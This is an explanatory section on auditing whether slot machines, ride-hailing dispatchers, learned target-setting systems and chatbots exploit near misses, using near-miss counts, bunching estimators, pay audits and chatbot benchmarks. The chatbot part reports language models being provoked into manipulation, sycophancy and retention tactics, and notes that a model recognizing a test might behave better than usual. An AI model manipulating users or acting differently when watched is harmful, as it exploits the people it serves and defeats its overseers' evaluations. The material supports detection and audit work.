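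## How to detect it from data

How much an auditor can prove about whether a company keeps people just short of a target depends on what the auditor can see. Overall results may show that near misses are too common to be chance. Individual records may show that people close to a target get different treatment. Finding out whether the software learned to do this usually requires access to the system and its history.

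### Counting near misses

Exploitation is easiest to detect in a game with known odds. Suppose a slot machine has three independent reels, each of which shows the jackpot symbol one time in ten. A near miss, in which the first two reels show the symbol and the third doesn't, should occur on 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.9% of spins. An auditor should therefore expect about 90 near misses in 10,000 spins, with a standard deviation of about 9. A count of 100 would not be unusual, but 500 would be far too many to attribute to chance.

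A count of 500 would suggest that the machine replaces some ordinary losses with near misses, as Universal's machines did in Nevada. The British Gambling Commission's *RTS 7* forbids this substitution and bans changing the odds during play. Testing the random number generator alone would not catch the substitution. The Indiana Administrative Code requires generators to pass a chi-squared test, which measures how far observed counts are from expected ones. Universal's machines could have passed, because they altered only how losses looked. The auditor therefore has to count the symbols that players see.

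Working out the expected rate is harder, because the odds can differ from what the visible reels suggest. Many machines draw from a longer hidden list of stops, called a virtual reel, and then turn the physical reel to the matching position. *Slot machine structural characteristics* (Harrigan, 2007) analyses a sample game in which the top symbol fills 2 of the 22 visible stops on the first reel (9%) but only 2 of the 64 hidden ones (3%). The game pays back 85.6% of one-coin bets, but a calculation based on the visible reels would give 185%.

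A manufacturer can also use the hidden list to create near misses without interfering with the draw. In an example from *Slot Machines* (Harrigan, 2007), a jackpot symbol has one of 72 hidden stops, and the blanks on either side of it have five each. In 72 spins, the symbol lands on average once on the winning line and ten times just above or below it. On an evenly weighted reel, it would land just above or below the line only twice for each time on it. *Psychophysiological arousal signatures of near-misses in slot machine play* (Dixon, Harrigan and colleagues, 2011) quotes a 2007 Ontario standard that allowed up to 12 near misses for each time on the line.

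The machine in this example would pass a test based on its hidden reels but fail one based on the reels that players see. Auditors should run both, because the first can detect a machine that alters its results after the draw, and the second can detect a design that makes the jackpot look closer than it is.

Reels can also differ from one another. Harrigan and Dixon, in *PAR Sheets, probabilities, and slot machine play*, used freedom-of-information requests to get the design documents for four games in Ontario. In one of them, Lucky Larry's Lobstermania, a bonus round requires a lobster on each of the first three reels. Those reels have 2, 5 and 6 lobsters among 47, 46 and 48 stops, so a near miss with lobsters on the second and third reels but not the first occurs on 1.3% of plays. An auditor who knew only that the bonus comes up once in about 1,730 plays, and assumed identical reels, would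 expect this near miss on 0.64% of plays. After 10,000 plays, they would count about 130 instead of the expected 64, and might wrongly conclude that the machine was altering its results.

Even an auditor who knows the correct expected rate can miss manipulation aimed at a few people. If a system tripled near misses for only 2% of players, the overall rate would rise from 0.9% to just 0.936%. The auditor would need about half a million spins to have a good chance of detecting the change, and still wouldn't know whom it affected.

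### Spikes around a threshold

Economists have to estimate from data how many drivers would finish a week one ride short of a bonus if the bonus threshold did not exist. They can use a bunching estimator, a method they first developed to study taxes. They count how many drivers finish at each number of rides, set aside the counts near the threshold, and fit a smooth curve to the rest. Extending the curve across the gap gives the estimate.

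For example, the curve might predict that 400 drivers would finish the week on each number of rides from 90 to 96. If there is a bonus for 96 rides, perhaps only 100 drivers finish on each number from 90 to 95, and 2,200 finish on exactly 96. The 1,800 drivers missing below the threshold match the 1,800 extra drivers at 96, which suggests that these drivers each did between one and six extra rides to earn the bonus.

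Bunching at a bonus target shows that drivers respond to the bonus, but not that anyone manipulated them. Allen and colleagues found that marathon runners also bunch just under four hours, although nobody changes that target as they approach it. When money is at stake, bunching doesn't show loss aversion either, because the money alone could explain it. *Reference Points for Retirement Behavior* (Seibold, 2021) addresses this problem by comparing 644 points at which German pension benefits change. The financial incentives could not account for the number of people who retire at the official ages, so the ages themselves seem to act as reference points.

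The size of a spike is also hard to interpret. A cash bonus creates a notch, where the payoff jumps, while loss aversion alone creates a kink, where only the payoff for each further unit changes. *Better Bunching, Nicer Notching* (Bertanha, McCallum and Seegert, 2021) shows that an analyst can't infer how strongly people respond from a spike at a kink without assuming something about how people differ.

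The earlier example of people with different stamina shows why. With a target of 3 and a λ of 2, everyone with a stamina between 1 and 1.5 finishes exactly on the target. With a λ of 3, the range widens to between 0.75 and 1.5. If 30% of people finish on the target, the group may be strongly loss-averse, or it may be less loss-averse but have more people with a stamina near 1.5. In Bertanha and colleagues' reanalysis of US tax data, the estimated response of married self-employed people fell from 0.77 to 0.55 under different assumptions, and could have been as low as 0.48.

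Researchers can check such an estimate by observing what happens when the threshold moves or by using a comparison group, as Goff (2022) proposes in *Partial Identification from Bunching at Kinks and Notches*. If a company raises its bonus threshold from 96 rides to 100, the spike should move too. If drivers still bunch at 96, something else is causing the bunching.

A spike just below a target is more suspicious than one on it. Firms have good reason to report earnings just below a threshold that triggers a tax, an example from the World Bank blog Development Impact. But a driver who stops at 95 rides gives up $100. If 700 drivers in the example above finished on 95 instead of 100, something probably stopped them. This obstacle, which economists call a friction, could be a deadline, a shortage of passengers or a dispatcher that held rides back, and the totals would look much the same in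 each case. If each person has a different target, the auditor should measure how far each result is from that person's own target.

A manipulative system doesn't have to leave a spike below the target, either. The bandit whose users had diminishing sensitivity chose the hardest target they could still meet. Those users would bunch just past the target, as drivers do with an honest bonus.

### One ride from the bonus

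With individual records, an auditor can compare the waits of drivers who need one more ride with those of similar drivers who need many more or have no bonus. The number of cases needed in each group is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ²,

where σ is the standard deviation of the waits and δ is the gap the auditor wants to detect. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a gap of that size. If σ is 8 minutes and δ is 2 minutes, each group needs about 250 cases. Detecting a gap of one minute takes four times as many.

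Real waits may vary more than this. If rides arrive at random and the average wait is ten minutes, as in the Asian city described earlier, the standard deviation is also ten minutes and each group needs about 390 cases. These counts assume that the cases, each a single wait like Domingo's 45 minutes, are independent. If each driver contributes 25 waits and any two of a driver's waits have a correlation of 0.1, each group needs about 850 cases instead of the original 250.

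Drivers close to a bonus differ from other drivers in ways that could themselves produce a gap. They have completed more rides, so they may be more experienced or have newer cars. They also tend to be late in a shift, when rides are scarcer and tired drivers may take breaks without going offline. The auditor can match drivers by place, hour, type of car and time worked, but not by anything the records leave out. Comparing the same driver's 96th ride in weeks with and without a bonus removes stable differences between drivers, but the weeks themselves may differ, because the company may offer bonuses when it expects to be short of drivers.

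A less obvious error comes from using only the waits that ended in a ride. Suppose every driver gets rides at random, one every ten minutes on average. Drivers far from a bonus give up after 20 minutes, while those who need one more ride wait up to an hour. The completed waits average 6.9 minutes in the first group and 9.9 in the second, so the dispatcher appears to hold back drivers near a bonus even though it treats everyone the same. Dividing the number of rides by the total minutes spent waiting, including unfinished waits, corrects the error and gives one ride per ten minutes in both groups. The auditor should also time the wait until the first offer, because drivers near a bonus turn down fewer offers.

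Randomizing the targets accounts for differences between drivers that the records don't cover. A company could randomly give half its drivers a target of 90 rides and the other half a target of 100 once they had completed 85. The two groups would have a similar mix of experience, fatigue and working hours when they got their targets. If bonuses didn't affect dispatch, both groups should get their next few offers equally quickly. Setting the targets at the start of the week would work less well, because the targets would influence which drivers reached 89 rides.

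The same approach works for game difficulty. An auditor can compare the boards given to players one win from a reward with those given to players further away. Having a computer program play the boards is better than comparing the players' own results, because people may play worse when tired or nervous. In either setting, the comparison should not align people's data by the day they reached the target, because doing so can create the phantom bump found in badge data.

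### What pay audits have managed

*Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025) audited Uber's pay using data that drivers have a legal right to obtain. The researchers worked with Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that requests records from Uber on drivers' behalf. They analysed more than 1.5 million trips by 258 UK drivers between 2016 and 2024, focusing on the period after Uber introduced "dynamic pricing" in 2023. Before then, Uber took a fixed share of each fare. Afterwards, it set the passenger's price and the driver's pay separately for each trip.

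The audit was not designed to study bonuses. Average hourly pay, adjusted for inflation and including time spent waiting for rides, fell from £22.20 in the year before the change to £19.06 in the year after. Uber's median share of the fare rose from 25% to 29%, and on some trips it was more than half. In most months since 2023, drivers spent more time waiting than carrying passengers.

Binns and colleagues say they can't attribute these changes to dynamic pricing, because demand and the number of drivers changed at the same time. Their drivers had also volunteered, so they may have had more problems with Uber than most. A test of waits near a bonus would partly avoid the first problem, because it compares drivers working at the same time.

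Testing whether old patterns still predict pay can help detect a change in an algorithm. In the same study, a model trained on 2022 trips was far worse at predicting 2023 pay than guessing the average, but a model trained on 2017 trips explained 79% of the variation in 2023 pay. The 2022 model's failure may therefore be partly due to the 2022 records, in which at least one field had changed its meaning, and not only to the new pricing.

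Such problems are common in data that a company organizes for its own use. Each driver's data request typically produced 40 to 45 files. The files had no trip number linking fares to payments, so the researchers had to match fares and payments by time. They could not calculate Uber's share for about a year after the field changed. An audit of bonuses would also need every offer and refusal, and each week's bonus terms. Drivers could supply the terms from screenshots if the files left them out.

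Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Fairness in Black-box Algorithmic Markets*, used public data on 81 million ride-hailing trips in Chicago to build a model that imitates the companies' fare formulas, then used it to estimate what taxi passengers would have paid for the same journeys. About 15% would clearly have paid less and under 1% clearly more. The model's estimates were typically off by about $5, so this method can detect large price differences but could easily miss a small adjustment for certain people. The researchers mention drivers' suspicion that the apps make some Quest bonuses harder to finish, but they lacked the data to investigate it.

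In the UK and the EU, Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to a copy of their data, and Article 20 gives them part of it in a machine-readable form. One driver's files don't show how the dispatcher treated others, so drivers have to pool their records. The EU's directive on platform work adds a right to know the main factors that automated systems use. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, approved researchers can request data from the largest online platforms to study systemic risks, which is more useful for studying feeds than driver bonuses.

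### Changing one input at a time

An auditor who can run the software can change a single item in one driver's record and run the dispatcher again, so they don't have to find two similar drivers.

An auditor can test the dispatcher more reliably by changing a driver's bonus target than by changing the number of rides completed. A driver with 95 rides is one ride away from a target of 96 and 41 away from a target of 136, with the same location, hours and history. Changing the ride count could create an implausible record, such as five rides in 50 hours, and the software might react to that instead of the distance to the target. If the dispatcher offers this driver the next request 12% of the time with the nearer target and 20% with the further one, it is withholding requests from drivers who are close to a bonus. Even if the auditor sees only the decisions and not the probabilities, about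 325 runs of each version are enough to detect a difference this large. A computer could finish these runs quickly without making any real driver wait.

A dispatcher with no data on bonuses would pass this test automatically, even if it had learned to use hours online as a substitute. The auditor can catch this by also varying the hours and comparing the dispatcher with a copy trained on records from a period without bonuses.

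Another test is to train two copies of a target-setting system, one on simulated people with loss aversion and one on simulated people without it. Comparing only how often people fail can be misleading. In the earlier example of a bandit choosing targets, the prize is the reason people miss often, while loss aversion is the reason they miss narrowly. People with a λ of 2 finish 0.1 or 0.2 short of the targets the bandit settles on. People with a λ of 1 do 2 units of work whatever the target. The bandit still scores higher when they miss, because it doesn't give out the prize, but every target from 2.5 to 4 gets the same score, so they miss by between 0.5 and 2.

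The simulation's results depend on its assumptions about people. It can show that a system would exploit loss aversion if people had it, but the auditor needs real records to find out how many users are loss-averse.

### Testing chatbots

Researchers can test a chatbot without seeing its code by sending it messages. *DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 language models with 660 prompts designed to provoke six kinds of manipulative or harmful behaviour. Three of those models also judged all the replies. They detected the behaviour each prompt was meant to provoke in 48% of cases on average, ranging from 13% for sycophancy to 79% for changing the meaning of a text the user had asked the model to rephrase or summarize.

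The rate for "user retention" was 77%, ranging from 41% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 97% for Llama 3 70B. But the category covers attempts to create a sense of friendship, and nobody measured whether these made people stay longer. The prompts were also meant to provoke bad behaviour, so the figures don't show how often it occurs in ordinary use. The models, from 2024 or earlier, are now well out of date.

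DarkBench collects one reply per prompt, so it can't detect behaviour that develops during a conversation. *CoMPASS* (2026) describes a later benchmark, AnthroBench, that looks for 14 humanlike behaviours in five-turn conversations. For nine of them, at least half of the cases first appeared after the opening turn. *CompanionSafe* (2026) tests companion chatbots in conversations of up to seven turns. One language model plays a user with a set personality and pushes the chatbot towards unsafe behaviour. The chatbot gets no information about the test, which matters because a model that recognized a test might behave better than usual.

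An auditor could adapt these methods to look for near-miss targets. Simulated users with a goal of 10,000 steps might tell a fitness chatbot that they had walked 6,000, 9,800 or 10,200, and then ask for the next day's goal. A chatbot that raised the goal most after 9,800 steps would deserve a closer look.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) points out that all such benchmarks are limited because manipulation succeeds only if it changes a real person's view. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes an experiment that comes closer to measuring this by planting manipulative suggestions in otherwise natural conversations with real people. Each suggestion came just before a decision, such as which of two hotels to choose, so the researchers could see whether people followed it. The same design could test whether people keep chatting after a chatbot tells them they have nearly reached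 a goal.

### Learned or written

Kran and colleagues conclude that some models are "explicitly designed" to favour their developers' products. The models' replies to prompts show that they favour these products, but not that anyone intended it. Similarly, a dispatcher's delay of a driver's last ride doesn't show that anyone intended the delay. An auditor needs the company's records to find out where either behaviour came from.

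Saved copies of the system from different stages of training are the most useful evidence of whether it learned to set near-miss targets or was programmed to. An auditor can run the same 10,000 recorded situations through each copy and count how many targets fall just beyond what the person usually manages. If the share is 5% before training, 12% after a month and 30% after six months, the system probably learned the pattern. If the share is already 30% before training, someone probably wrote a rule or limited the system to targets in that range. A sudden jump on the day of a software release also suggests that the company's staff changed something, and the code history should show what.

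When it is unclear whether a designer or an algorithm chose a target, A/B test records can help if they show who or what proposed each version. Both may still share responsibility. For instance, a designer might allow targets between 5% and 15% above a person's average, and an algorithm might then find that 8% gets the most work from that person.

Repeating the training helps separate a reliable result from an accident. If 18 out of 20 runs with different random starting points produce near misses, the score and the data are probably responsible. The auditor can then find the cause by changing one part of the score at a time. In the bandit example, the cause would be the cost of prizes.

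All of this depends on the company having kept the records. *Gaming Device Control Programs*, from Ontario's gambling regulator (AGCO), offers a partial model. It requires an independent review of the source code for new machines and a time-stamped log of at least the last 100 significant events, including changes to a game's settings. For a system that retrains every night, 100 entries would cover little more than three months. Reviewing the source code would also miss a learned target, because the bandit runs the same code whether it has settled on a target of 2 or 3.1. Only its eight stored averages would differ.
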